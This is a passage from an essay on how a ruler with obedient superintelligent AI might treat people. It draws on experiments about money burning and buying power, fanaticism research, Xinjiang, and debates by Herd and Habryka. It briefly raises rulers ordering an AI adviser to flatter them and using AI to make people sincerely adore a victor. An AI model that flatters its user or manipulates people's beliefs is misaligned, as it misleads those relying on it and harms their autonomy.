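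In later experiments, players whose decisions counted could not lose money to anyone else's decision. In one of Zizzo's, the computer carried out the decisions of only one player, chosen at random, and about half still paid to destroy others' money. *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning* (Celse, 2021) let only one person in each pair destroy money, and studied 184 people who had less than their partners. About 35 percent of them destroyed some. Those who did destroyed almost twice as much when the players had earned their money in a mouse-clicking contest as when a computer had handed it out at random, so unfairness can't be the whole explanation.

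These studies offer more evidence about people at the bottom than about people at the top. The most worrying result about those at the top is from Zizzo's *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (2016). When he let people steal as well as destroy, the players he had arbitrarily favoured were about twice as aggressive. But a victor with more than it could use would have less reason to steal.

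All these sums were small. The small sacrifice is realistic, because a victor would give up almost nothing by hurting people. But its victims could lose their homes or their lives, and many people who would destroy a stranger's £5 would never do that much harm.

### Paying for power itself

Other economists have tested whether people will pay for power over strangers when it brings them nothing else. Pikulina and Tergiman's *Preferences for power* (2020) found that a substantial fraction will. Gomez-Martinez and Herz's *Who wants Power?* (2025) reports a stricter test with 1,800 people in six countries. Participants first chose between ways of dividing money between two strangers, until the researchers had found two divisions that each participant liked equally. Participants could then pay to choose between those two divisions themselves instead of letting someone else choose. They had no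 money or prestige to gain, and their earlier choices implied that they didn't care which division was chosen.

Of the 1,514 people for whom the method worked, 41 percent paid to keep the decision, 40 percent paid nothing and 19 percent paid to avoid it. Those who paid to keep it gave up about 8 percent of their money on average. They also tended to care less about equality and to view strong leaders and social hierarchies more favorably.

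*The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025) looked at what people do with such power. Two players started with $12.30 each, and one could spend up to $2 for the power to change the other's pay. Over several rounds, 28 percent of the players bought power and never used it to lower their partner's pay, 10 percent bought it and never used it to raise their partner's pay, and 37 percent both raised and lowered it at least once. The other 24 percent bought power at most once. The 10 percent matches the top of Herd's estimate of how many likely rulers are truly horrible, but taking a few dollars from a stranger is much less cruel than torture.

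Gidseg's players often bought more power than they used, and they bought about as much whether or not their partners would find out who held it. Many seem to have liked having power over another person without wanting to use all of it or be known for having it. Like Pettit's doorkeeper, who holds every door open but keeps the keys, a victor with those tastes might leave people alone but would refuse to share power.

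Neri and Rommeswinkel's *Decision Rights* is more reassuring. In its experiment, most people valued the right to decide because they disliked interference from others, not because they enjoyed power over them. A victor would already have ended all such interference, so it could satisfy that wish without interfering with anyone else.

### Bowing to the emperor

Governments care about rank too. Imperial Germany, for example, built battleships before the First World War partly because its leaders wanted Britain to treat them as equals. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon measured countries' status by which other countries sent them diplomats, and compared it with their material strength. Countries with less status than their strength would suggest were more likely to start wars and smaller armed disputes. Starting and winning such conflicts also tended to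 raise a country's status over the next five to ten years.

In their research review *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (2014), Allan Dafoe, Renshon and Paul Huth separated status, meaning a country's rank, from a reputation for standing firm, which can deter enemies. Researchers struggle to tell how much each matters, because leaders who talk about national honour might have either in mind and have reasons to misrepresent what they believe. A victor with no enemies to deter would have no use for a reputation for firmness, but it could still want rank.

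It is hard to say what Renshon's findings imply for a victor. No rival would outrank it, so it might feel no need to prove its status. But if most of the world despised it, the gap between its strength and the respect it received would be larger than any in his data. In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), Renshon tested political and military leaders and found that fear of losing status made them more likely to keep putting money into a failing investment. Leaders who felt powerful were less affected, which is some reason to think secure power would make a victor less sensitive about its status.

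Ming China, whose emperors claimed to rank above all other rulers, was both generous and dangerous to its neighbours. The court often gave foreign envoys gifts worth more than the tribute they brought, if they bowed to the emperor. In 1406, though, the Yongle emperor sent a claimant to the Vietnamese throne home under escort, and Vietnamese forces killed the claimant. The emperor responded by invading and annexing Vietnam.

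### Richer, admired or obeyed

A victor who wanted status might want to be richer than everyone else, to be admired, or to dominate people.

After thousandfold growth, a single ruler could give everyone ten times today's average income, keep 99 percent of world output, and still be about 800 billion times richer than anyone else. If he only wanted to be the richest, he could be this generous without losing his place. But if he wanted to be richer than others by the largest possible multiple, abundance wouldn't make him more willing to share, because doubling everyone else's income would halve that multiple whether the economy was a thousand or a million times larger than today's. He might keep people poor for that reason, but it wouldn't require him to arrest them for what they said.

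A victor might still make petty rules to protect his status. In 1574, when some merchants could afford to dress like lords, Elizabeth I's government reserved purple silk for the royal family and the highest nobles. A victor might similarly forbid anyone to build a taller palace than his, which would restrict liberty but leave most of life unaffected.

A victor who wanted admiration might have to compete with the dead. Suetonius writes that when Julius Caesar saw a statue of Alexander the Great in Spain, he sighed that he had done nothing memorable at an age when Alexander had already conquered the world. A victor could try to outdo Alexander by ending disease or building a monument the size of the Moon. He would need to repress people only if he couldn't bear critics.

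Domination is different because it requires people who would rather not obey. Someone who enjoys making others submit gets much less out of it if they are free to leave, so he needs some way to make them stay.

### The urge to lord it over people

Herd's opponent in an online debate accepts that powerful people have some charity in them, but thinks they also have an urge to lord it over others, and that where the gap in power is huge, this urge will do more harm than the charity does good. He thinks some people would end up under a kind master and many under a cruel one. He points out that Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, and infers that abuse depends mostly on the difference in power.

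Leopold's power let him abuse people in the Congo, but much of his motive came from the price of rubber. The two experiments in *I choose to be powerful* (2021) give the claim a little more support. Participants imagined living in a fictional society, and greater inequality made them more inclined to choose a job with power over one with status. But they only chose jobs, so the experiments don't show how they would treat other people.

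Abundance does make domination as easy as charity. Whether domination would do more harm than charity did good depends partly on how many people each would reach. A ruler could feed eight billion people with one order to the machines, but could personally humiliate far fewer. Even 10,000 unwilling courtiers would be only one person in 800,000. A ruling party could humiliate many more. The CCP has about 100 million members, and if each wanted two people to order about, that would be 200 million people, or one in 40. In this respect, people might be better off under a single ruler who enjoys domination than under a large party whose members do. But the limit on one ruler's reach disappears if he enjoys dominating people at a distance, for example by making whole nations bow to his portrait.

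### Would anything else satisfy the victor?

Optimists can reply that generosity also earns status. *Nice Guys Finish First* (Hardy and Van Vugt, 2006) found that people who gave more to their group gained more status, and that they gave more when others could see it. Chiefs on the Pacific coast of Canada competed for rank by giving away enormous quantities of goods at feasts called potlatches. This evidence is good, but it comes from people who had rough equals to impress. A ruler who owns everything may earn less status by giving someone a house, because the recipient may think he is only returning what he took.

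Herd adds that forced praise loses much of its appeal. He jokes that people might have to celebrate a weekly holiday in the ruler's honour for a decade or a millennium, but thinks most people would rather be remembered as a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy. This is plausible, but some dictators have wanted a lot of praise even though they could not trust it. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled gas-rich Turkmenistan until 2006, named January after himself and April after his mother, and made learner drivers study his book. Some of this may have been meant to test people's loyalty, which a victor with obedient machines wouldn't need to do. But Niyazov also said he didn't like seeing his own statues and that the people wanted them, so perhaps he wanted the praise to be sincere.

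A victor could also use AI to make people sincerely adore him. Herd concedes this and says it need not be very harmful in itself, though he thinks it fits poorly with a wish for people's approval. Anyone who values liberty would consider it worse than a compulsory holiday in the victor's honour, because people who resent the holiday can still keep their own opinion of him.

Another reply is that people can seek status in many different fields. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people envy one another less when their society has many different things to be good at. Computers have played chess better than any human since the late 1990s, yet people still care who is world champion. Renshon also found that countries care most about their rank within their own circle. This is fairly good evidence that the victor's subjects could find status among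 themselves. Having many fields would do less to restrain a victor who wants to win in all of them, like Nero, who received the crown at the Olympic Games even though he fell out of his chariot.

Finally, AI companions might bow, flatter and plead so convincingly that a victor lost interest in making people do it. If the companions could suffer, though, they would simply be new victims. Nobody has directly tested whether such an imitation would satisfy people, but Gidseg's experiment gives a hint. In some rounds, players could buy power only over their partners' "points", which were worth nothing. Many bought as much power over points as over money, which suggests that an imitation might satisfy them. But among players who only ever lowered their partners' pay, those who had played for money first bought much less power once only points were at stake. These players cared most that the harm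 was real, and they are the kind of people an imitation would most need to satisfy.

A better experiment would give some players far more money than the others, with no chance of retaliation, and let them choose between power over a real person and power over a convincing AI character. Researchers could afford stakes worth several months' wages if they ran it in a poor country. They could also raise the powerful players' wealth tenfold and see whether more of them left the others alone. Some would probably still pay extra for power over a real person, and it would be useful to know how many.

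## Ideologies that demand repression for its own sake

A victor who enjoys power over people might accept an AI character as a substitute, but one who thinks heresy must be stamped out would not, because he cares what real people believe. Repression is his goal, and abundance only makes it easier to achieve.

The earlier calculation about a free press shows why. A ruler nobody can overthrow has nothing to lose by allowing free speech, so he will allow it if he values it even slightly. But a believer hates what heretics would print, so he places a negative value on a free press, say −3. If censors would cost him 9, he tolerates the heretics because silencing them costs more than it is worth to him, but if machines cut that cost to zero, he silences them.

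Something similar happened in France without any machines. In 1598, after more than thirty years of civil wars, Henry IV let French Protestants, known as Huguenots, worship in certain places and keep fortified towns. His son had taken the towns by 1629 but let the Huguenots keep worshipping. In 1685 Louis XIV banned their worship, although they no longer had an army and his was the strongest in Europe. Perhaps 200,000 fled, including many skilled craftsmen. Fear of the Huguenots explains very little of Louis's decision, though status could explain part of it, since he may have wanted to look like Europe's leading Catholic king.

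### What makes someone a fanatic

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (David Althaus et al., 2026) discusses this danger at length. It defines ideological fanaticism by three traits. Fanatics are absolutely certain of their doctrine, like Rudolf Hess, who declared that Hitler was always right. They divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". They are willing to use any means, including mass murder.

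The most dangerous fanatics have all three traits. A Nazi who treated his racial theories as uncertain might change his mind, and one who refused to use violence would do much less harm. Strong moral convictions alone don't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King had them, but he listened to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

Fanatics also differ from sadists in that many would die for their cause, while sadists are usually self-interested. Herd's estimate of how many likely winners are truly horrible covers sadism and lack of empathy, so it might miss a sincere fanatic who is kind to his family and loves his own people.

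A fanatic's wishes can also be very hard to satisfy. Althaus and his co-authors mention a strict religious study group in Saudi Arabia in the early 1990s, some of whose members later joined al-Qaeda. The group banned *The Smurfs*, partly because the cartoon had one female character among many males. A victor with such strict views would have what Carlsmith calls meddling preferences about nearly everything, and no amount of wealth would make him indifferent to what other people watch.

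The essay estimates that 500 million to a billion people hold fanatical views, but the figure is very rough and relies mostly on surveys about political and religious violence. The essay counts only three authoritarian states as clearly fanatical: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. They have about 2 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of its output, so they are unlikely to build superintelligence first. In the essay's view, China's rulers long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with a more practical outlook, although they still enforce ideological conformity. But a small group could seize advanced AI inside a country that isn't fanatical.

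### Eight of the ten worst killings

The essay also examines the ten worst deliberate mass killings since 1800 and finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight. These include the Taiping Rebellion in 19th-century China, whose leader claimed to be a messiah, and the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Of the other two, the authors attribute the killings in Leopold II's Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between great powers.

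The ten killings account for 181 million deaths, or 68 percent of the deaths in all 116 events that killed more than 100,000 people. Of the deaths in events that killed more than 500,000, the authors attributed 69 percent to fanatical actors, 16 percent to non-fanatical ones and less than 3 percent to democracies.

They say they aren't historians and that many of their choices are debatable, such as splitting the Second World War into three entries. If they had adjusted for population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the list, leaving seven fanatical cases out of ten. They count fanaticism as a major cause if it was among the handful of most important ones, so they don't claim that all eight killings would have been avoided without it.

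One reader objected that the argument is circular because it counts only intentional deaths and then concludes that fanatics caused them. Althaus replied that people also kill deliberately for land, money or personal glory, so the result could have been different. He added that zealots were partly responsible for the Great Leap Forward, the largest famine excluded from the count.

This answers the charge of circularity. The filter also suits the present question, because a victor with robots and good medicine could easily prevent famine and disease, so deliberate killing would matter more. The essay also casts doubt on Herd's claim that mismanaged famines under dictatorships killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. The Holocaust alone killed six million Jews, so Herd's ratio would require at least 60 million famine deaths. That is about twice the essay's figure for the Great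 Leap Forward, and counting Stalin's purges or Cambodia would raise the required number further.

We also can't learn from a list of the worst killings how often fanatics in power commit them, because the list leaves out fanatics who killed few people. The category of fanaticism is flexible too. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people, mostly suspected communists, with American encouragement. When a sociologist raised this case, Althaus blamed fanatical anti-communism and said that the United States had failed to live up to its own liberal principles. That may be right, but communists excuse Stalin in much the same way, and the actions of the United States, as well as its professed principles, are evidence of how an American victor would behave.

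### Who would build a hell?

A fanatic who thinks his enemies deserve to suffer could use AI to punish them for as long as the machines kept running. To find out how common such wishes are, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept 1,084 who passed their quality checks. They asked whether people should create a hell, if one didn't already exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They also asked about making "deserving people" feel unbearable pain forever.

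Because people often answer such questions carelessly, the survey also included a stricter measure. It counted only respondents who agreed with the statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
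| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, so these respondents weren't thinking only of a few tyrants like Hitler. In a later discussion, Althaus put the share at about 16 to 19 percent for Chinese respondents, depending on the question, compared with 10 to 14 percent for Americans. Most people in China are atheist or agnostic, so wanting eternal punishment doesn't seem to require religious belief.

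A reader noticed a table in the supplementary material suggesting that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58 percent of humanity deserved eternal pain. Althaus explained that the table included nearly all respondents, even those who had failed the attention checks. Among those who passed, a quarter thought at least 10 percent of humanity deserved it. The reader answered that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, the rest might be less reliable too. Clare Harris, the co-author who analysed the data, replied that people clicking at random would rarely meet the strict measure, and that its results hardly changed when she included the careless respondents.

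Harris is right that random clicking would tend to lower the results in the table. Someone who chose at random would agree with the statement about three times in seven, pick "forever" one time in eleven, and nearly always choose at least 1 percent, so they would meet the strict measure only about 4 percent of the time. But people who agree with whatever a survey puts to them could still raise the results. In Pakistan, 51 percent of the respondents who passed the checks wanted to create hell, but only 25 percent also chose "forever", and fewer than 11 percent met the strict measure. Only 13 percent of the original Pakistani sample had passed the checks.

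The differences between countries are even less certain. The British and American respondents came from one online service and those in the other four countries from another. The translators were professionals, but a word like "evil" may still mean different things in Turkish and English.

It is hard to infer from these answers what a ruler would do. Many respondents probably meant only that they hated murderers, and few would want to listen to somebody scream for a week. Rulers also aren't a random sample of the public. But the paper points out that a victor with obedient AI might need to do little more than answer a question, and the machines would carry out the answer. The crew that bombed Hiroshima, for example, probably couldn't have killed the city's people by hand.

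Suppose 12 percent of possible victors would endorse a hell and only one in a hundred of those would build it. The chance of a hell would then be 0.12 percent. If an ordinary good victory is worth 1 and a hell is worth −1,000, that chance lowers the expected value by about 1.2, which is more than the good victory is worth. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who worry about extreme suffering pay attention to motives that very few rulers would act on.

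### Conquerors can be satisfied

In reply to a critic who blamed atrocities on imbalances of power, Althaus argued that fanatics are more dangerous than "pure conquerors", who want land or an empire. A conqueror has no particular reason to want anyone to suffer forever. He might also change his mind or accept a compromise, while many fanatics consider compromise a betrayal.

The essay describes how people with different values can gain from such compromises. A group that cared only about happiness and another that cared mainly about wisdom could agree to build a society whose members were both happy and wise. Nazis and Jews could not have made a similar bargain, because the Nazis wanted the Jews not to exist.

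Bargaining would do little to protect people from an unchecked victor of either kind, because they would have nothing the victor needed. They might make a deal before the victory, but a fanatic's promise would be worth less than most, since he would think the people he made it to were evil. The difference between a conqueror and a fanatic matters more after the victory. A conqueror's wish for obedience can be satisfied, and victory removes his reason to kill. The Uyghur ruler who submitted to the Mongols kept his throne, but a Jew in Nazi-occupied Poland could not save himself by submitting.

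A fanatical movement may keep punishing people after it runs out of its original enemies. Althaus and his co-authors describe "purity spirals", in which members prove their loyalty by demanding ever harsher punishments and accusing one another of weakness. During the French Revolution, Maximilien Robespierre sent former allies to the guillotine before other revolutionaries guillotined him in July 1794. This danger is greater under a ruling party than under a single ruler, who has nobody to outdo, though a single ruler could still keep adding to the list of sins he punishes.

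### Xinjiang

About 11.6 million Uyghurs live in Xinjiang, in north-western China. Most are Muslims and speak a Turkic language. Amodei cites the Chinese Communist Party's treatment of them as evidence of what the party would do with more power. The case is hard to interpret because the party has had reasons to fear some Uyghurs and also wants to change what Uyghurs believe.

The Chinese government says it was fighting terrorism. In July 2009, riots in Xinjiang's capital, Ürümqi, killed 197 people by the official count, most of them Han Chinese. In March 2014, attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, in the south-west. The government says its camps were vocational centres that taught Mandarin, law and job skills and turned people away from extremism. It says all trainees had graduated by December 2019 and that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since the end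 of 2016.

The UN human rights office published its own assessment in August 2022, based on Chinese laws, official statistics, leaked documents and interviews with 40 people. It found that the authorities had detained people arbitrarily and on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019, and that allegations of torture and sexual violence were credible. It concluded that the abuses may amount to crimes against humanity. China dismissed the assessment as disinformation. Outside researchers commonly estimate that the camps held about a million people.

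Some of the UN office's evidence concerns ordinary religious and family life. Xinjiang's rules against extremism applied to veils and "irregular" beards. In 2018 the region carried out 243 sterilisations for every 100,000 people, compared with 32 in China as a whole. Its birth rate fell by almost half between 2017 and 2019.

The most visible repression has since eased. Associated Press reporters who visited in 2021 found that much of the razor wire and many of the checkpoints had gone from the cities. But many people had gone to prison. Human Rights Watch found official figures showing that Xinjiang had prosecuted more than 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021. In 2023 the Dui Hua Foundation, which campaigns for Chinese prisoners, reported that Rahile Dawut, an anthropologist who had studied Uyghur shrines, was serving a life sentence. The UN human rights office said in August 2024 that many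 of the laws and policies it had criticised were still in place.

Growing wealth did not prevent any of this. In the 1980s, when China was very poor, the party let Uyghurs reopen many mosques that it had closed under Mao. Output per person grew about tenfold between 1990 and 2017, when mass detention began. In a secret 2014 speech, which the New York Times later published, Xi Jinping said that living standards in Xinjiang had risen while violence had increased. He concluded that economic development would not bring security by itself. Wealth also helped the government pay for repression. The researcher Adrian Zenz found that Xinjiang's security spending nearly doubled in 2017.

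Fear could explain much of China's policy toward Uyghurs. Sheena Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici argue that Chinese officials became alarmed between 2014 and 2016, when they learned of contacts between Uyghurs and armed groups in Syria and South-East Asia. A frightened government might detain a hundred harmless people to catch one attacker, especially if it cared little about the harmless ones. An unchecked victor would have much less to fear from foreign militants.

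But officials often described the problem as one of belief. The party gave them a script for students who came home to find their relatives missing. They were to say that the relatives were "infected" with unhealthy thoughts and would be free only once the virus was gone. Wang Yongzhi, who ran a county in southern Xinjiang, worried that locking up so many people would damage the economy and cause resentment. He released more than 7,000 detainees, whom an obedient machine would have kept locked up, and the party prosecuted him.

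The party's treatment of other minorities helps separate the two motives. In 2020 Inner Mongolia began teaching several school subjects in Mandarin instead of Mongolian, and many families kept their children at home in protest. The region had seen hardly any recent violence, and the authorities arrested protesters but did not build mass camps. This suggests that the party built the camps more out of fear of terrorism than out of doctrine, but that it puts pressure on minority languages and customs more out of a belief in one national identity. The party may also expect a uniform country to be easier to rule, so even the pressure on languages could serve its interests.

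If that reading is right, a CCP with no rivals might close the prisons and still try to raise Uyghur children to speak Mandarin and have no religion. This would fit Delaney's forecast of a comfortable future in which nearly everyone is culturally Han Chinese.

### When doctrine follows interest

Many people think rulers adopt doctrines mainly to justify what they already want. Althaus's critic compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant, which would trample just as many people without him. He argued that European colonisers would have fought for land and labour whatever they believed. He made an exception for Stalin's Great Purge, which he blamed on ideology because he thought it was so useless and self-destructive.

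Colonial slavery is his side's best example. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that racism was a consequence of slavery, not its cause. Spodek, in *More on Eric Williams's “Slavery was not born of racism”*, quotes the historian Moses Ochonu, who calls this view axiomatic among scholars of Atlantic slavery. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Lash, Cash, & Cotton in the Imperial-Commercial & Early SteamPower Age*, also describes race as an idea rich societies created to rationalise their brutality. The historian Barbara Fields, in *Slavery, Race and Ideology in the United States of America* (1990), objects to histories that treat slavery as if its main purpose had been to produce white supremacy, when slaveholders were in business to produce cotton, sugar, rice and tobacco.

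Virginia's laws support the view that slaveholders changed their ideology to protect their economic interests. English colonists had often justified slavery by saying that Africans were heathens. When some enslaved people became Christians, this justification threatened the planters' claim to own them. In 1667 the colony's assembly declared that baptism did not make a slave free, and lawmakers increasingly relied on race instead of religion to justify slavery.

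If doctrines usually follow interests in this way, abundance should weaken them, because a victor with robots has no need to justify slavery. The American South later provided a rough test. Machines picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by the end of the 1960s, so white landowners needed far fewer black workers. Many white southerners still fought to keep segregation. In 1962, groups called Citizens' Councils gave about 200 black people one-way bus tickets to northern cities, partly to embarrass northern liberals. Legal segregation ended soon afterwards, but largely because of black protest and federal power, neither of which would restrain an unchecked victor. The racism that grew up around slavery therefore outlasted much of the need for black labour, although that need had fallen only recently.

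Knowing whether a ruler's doctrine or his interests came first helps show whether the doctrine follows those interests. Virginia's planters owned slaves before they had worked out a racial theory of slavery, while Hitler published his views on Jews eight years before he took power. It also matters whether persecution stops once its victims submit, or once their labour or land is no longer useful. Cases where persecution harms the persecutors are especially informative, because a doctrine that exists only to serve an interest should give way when it harms that interest, as it did in Virginia.

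In September 1942 Curt von Gienanth, the German army's commander in occupied Poland, complained that the SS was taking away Jewish workers his factories needed. He counted 300,000 Jews among roughly a million industrial workers, said about 100,000 of those Jews were skilled, and asked for a delay to protect war production. Some German officials had a material motive for the killing, because food was short and they wanted fewer people to feed, but Germany also badly needed weapons. The army removed Gienanth from his post within weeks. In October Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered that the remaining Jewish arms workers be gathered in camps, and added that one day they too should disappear, as Hitler wished.

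## Whether secure power makes rulers better or worse

Himmler died less than three years after giving that order. An unchecked victor with very good medicine might live for thousands of years, so what he wanted when he won could matter less than what he came to want later. Most people would expect him to get worse. A famous statement of this view is the historian Lord Acton's 1887 remark that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely.

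Herd thinks Acton noticed a real pattern and misread it. He believes people become ruthless while they compete for power and fear losing it, and that a ruler who no longer did either would slowly become a better person. He says that secure power "purifies". In 2026 he debated this with an opponent who expects an all-powerful ruler to treat people terribly. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, revised them about ten times in response to each other, and still disagreed when they published both.

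### Safety, honest advice and time

Herd argues that no ruler in history has been safe. A king who lost his throne might be killed, and so might his children, so even a mild man had reasons to strike first. Herd believes that how people act depends heavily on how threatened they feel, and that their conduct shapes their character over the years. Nobody could threaten an unchecked victor, so he would have little use for suspicion or aggression.

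He would also have an AI adviser with no reason to flatter him. His critics would call him a tyrant, a child and a buffoon, and Herd expects him to ask the AI whether they had a point. He could order it to soften its answers, but he would remember giving the order, whereas people usually don't notice when they fool themselves. Herd thinks anyone strong-willed enough to win control of the world would see such an order as weakness.

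Finally, the victor would have plenty of time. Herd doubts that many people could keep up a grudge for centuries or would stick to one narrow plan.

Herd uses "purification" to mean that a ruler's beliefs and values become more consistent with one another. This helps only if the ruler already wished people well on balance. Someone with more sadism than empathy would become a more consistent sadist. Herd expects most people to end up wanting others to be happy and free, while keeping a great deal for their own projects. One reader found this far too specific, and compared Herd to a Christian who can't imagine anyone living forever without once trying to worship God. Herd answered that he didn't need the ruler's values to change, because an average person's goodwill would do a lot of good given enough power. That claim is easier to defend, but it no longer depends on power improving anyone.

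### Where 90 to 99 percent comes from

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one powerful person at 90 to 99 percent. He assigns the remaining 1 to 10 percent to truly horrible rulers. These figures depend mainly on his guess that about 1 percent of the population, and perhaps 10 percent of the people who might end up with absolute power, have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure.

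His one historical check is less encouraging. He looked at hereditary rulers who had lived fairly free of pressure, and about half seemed to have ruled well. The others had served the nobles around them and ignored the commoners. Herd thinks an unbiased AI would counter the nobles' influence at least some of the time. But if only half of these rulers did well, his forecast of 90 percent or more depends heavily on the AI adviser and the extra time. A reader also warned that kings have always had reason to spread the story of the good king deceived by his advisers. Herd calls one part of his reasoning "awfully weak" and says he found almost no other close analysis of the question.

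Extra time also helps less than it seems to if the ruler might do something irreversible. Suppose that each year he has a 1 percent chance of beginning to reflect seriously on what he wants, and a 0.5 percent chance of changing his own mind in a way that permanently prevents such reflection. Even if he lived forever, the chance that he would reflect first is about 67 percent. If the yearly chance of the irreversible change were only 0.01 percent, that figure would be about 99 percent.

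Herd thinks locking in one's present values would be strange. But a religious ruler might do it to make sure he never lost his faith. One of Herd's readers said he would want a mild version himself, with his mind reset to its present state if he ever found that he had filled the universe with torture chambers.

### An adviser who always agrees

Herd's opponent thinks the honest adviser may never exist, because rulers have always liked yes-men and he expects them to want a yes-man AI. As evidence, he cites the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what the government does. This shows that governments want obedience, which isn't quite the same as wanting flattery. A ruler might want an AI that follows orders and also tells him the truth. But Herd concedes that leaders tend to collect flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that some would tell the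 AI to flatter them. The opponent expects a ruler with such an AI to gradually lose touch with reality, seeing himself as more and more important and other people as less real.

The opponent also doubts that abundance would protect people whom the ruler doesn't need. A ruler with plenty to spare could create new creatures that he liked better than humans, or keep a few humans and discard the rest. If he did want to help people, he might impose his own idea of what was good for them. The opponent gives conversion therapy for gay people and the communist project of creating a New Soviet Man as examples.

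Another reader doubted that comfort makes people grow. The reader asked us to imagine a three-year-old who gets everything he asks the AI for and faces difficulty only when he requests it. He probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult, and the reader saw no clear reason to expect more of a grown man in the same position. People often start to examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and a ruler with superb entertainment could put off that examination indefinitely. The comparison is a little unfair, since an adult has already learned that other people have feelings, but it does show that Herd's mechanism needs a ruler who wants to improve as well as one who is safe.

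Herd's opponent would rather spread powerful AI widely. He notes that famines killed millions in India under British rule and stopped after independence. That is a good argument for accountable government, although a victor with robots could prevent famines without being accountable to anyone. Herd replies that if everyone had AI able to invent new weapons, the most vicious person would strike first. Both men would prefer that nobody build obedient superintelligence.

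### What Putin would want if he knew more

Herd tries to predict what a ruler would actually do. A related debate concerns what a ruler would want after ideal reflection, which Yudkowsky called extrapolated volition in a 2004 proposal. He gave the example of someone who wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes and wrongly guesses box A. In a clear sense they want box B, because they would choose it if they knew where the diamond was. Extrapolated volition applies the same reasoning to everything a person might learn or think through.

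Yudkowsky called humanity's combined version coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In April 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, applied the idea to one person in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. He asked what Putin would do if he had everything he wanted, faced no threat to his rule, could make himself wiser, and could learn any fact he liked.

Habryka thinks Putin is probably a pretty bad man, but that much of his cruelty serves to keep him in power. He draws on *The Dictator's Handbook*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, which argues that the leader of a small ruling clique has to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whatever his own preferences. Putin probably enjoys admiration, but he may not enjoy faking elections or getting rid of disloyal generals. He also has friends and people he loves. Most people want children who will have children of their own,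 and Habryka thinks that wish alone would eventually fill space with people living recognisably human lives.

Habryka then considers a vengeful ruler who tortures an enemy forever, or even thousands of enemies. This would be horrible, but the victims would be a tiny part of a future containing trillions of happy people. For the suffering to outweigh that happiness, the ruler would have to create and torture trillions of copies of the enemy, and Habryka thinks very few people would want to do that.

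Habryka argues that an indifferent ruler would have no reason to create victims. If the ruler wanted only meat from cows, the most efficient "cow" would be a mass of muscle and fat cells with no mind. He expects the same of anything else built purely for use, because a designer would leave out the capacity to suffer unless that capacity was useful.

He is more than 90 percent confident that Putin's extrapolated volition would turn out well, and puts the chance that Putin actively wants people to suffer at around 3 percent. He would choose Putin's extrapolated values over those of a dog, or of a current AI model left to itself. He thinks it would be foolish to run a much greater risk of an empty or inhuman future just to keep Putin from shaping it. He admits he wrote the post quickly.

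### Ruthlessness, by-products and rulers who never reflect

Several readers thought that people can come to value a trait for its own sake after using it as a means to something else. Someone who spends forty years crushing rivals may come to admire ruthlessness and defend it when he no longer needs it. One reader knew ambitious scholarship winners who bragged about being "cold-blooded killers" at work and in amateur sport, where there was little to gain from it. Habryka replied that people get bored, and that reflection tends to weaken attachments they picked up by accident. This seems right about some habits, but a man who is proud of his toughness may see softening as a failure, and so have a reason to reflect in ways that keep him tough.

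Hatred could survive in a similar way. The writer Kaj Sotala described a person who hates Bob so compulsively that no amount of Bob's pain is enough. If this person realised that more reflection might lead him to let Bob go, he could steer his reflection to avoid that. Habryka called this a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse. Another reader gave the example of a religious zealot who wants sinners in hell. Learning that there is no God might not change his mind, because by then he might want hell for its own sake, as part of a just world.

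Another objection to the claim about indifferent rulers is that people can cause great suffering without wishing harm. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, and hardly any of the customers wish chickens harm. The chickens suffer because customers value cheap meat more than the chickens' comfort. With enough wealth, a ruler could grow meat without animals, as Habryka suggests, and very little concern for suffering would be enough to make him do it. But a reader pointed out that a little concern is enough only if the ruler has no competing motive. A ruler who loved authentic wilderness might fill a thousand planets with it, including the parasites and starvation. Efficiency, ignorance, taste or curiosity could each be enough to lead an indifferent ruler to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

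Perhaps the most damaging reply is that Putin might never reflect. Few people enjoy changing their minds, and he might not listen to an AI that told him he was wrong about something important. Habryka answered that Putin is competent and understands the value of intelligence, so over centuries he would surely make himself smarter. He thinks a ruler would have to make an effort to stagnate for that long. Another reader replied that Putin could become much smarter without re-examining his values, and might even lock them in, since his present values would favour that. Habryka accepts that in most of the ways Putin might come to power, the outcome would be much dumber than ideal reflection. His argument is therefore about what a ruler's values contain, and is less reassuring about what the ruler would do.

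Part of the disagreement is moral, and evidence about Putin couldn't settle that part. One reader would prefer no future to a paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physics allows. For him, Bob's fate alone would make Putin's victory worse than extinction.

### Which comes first

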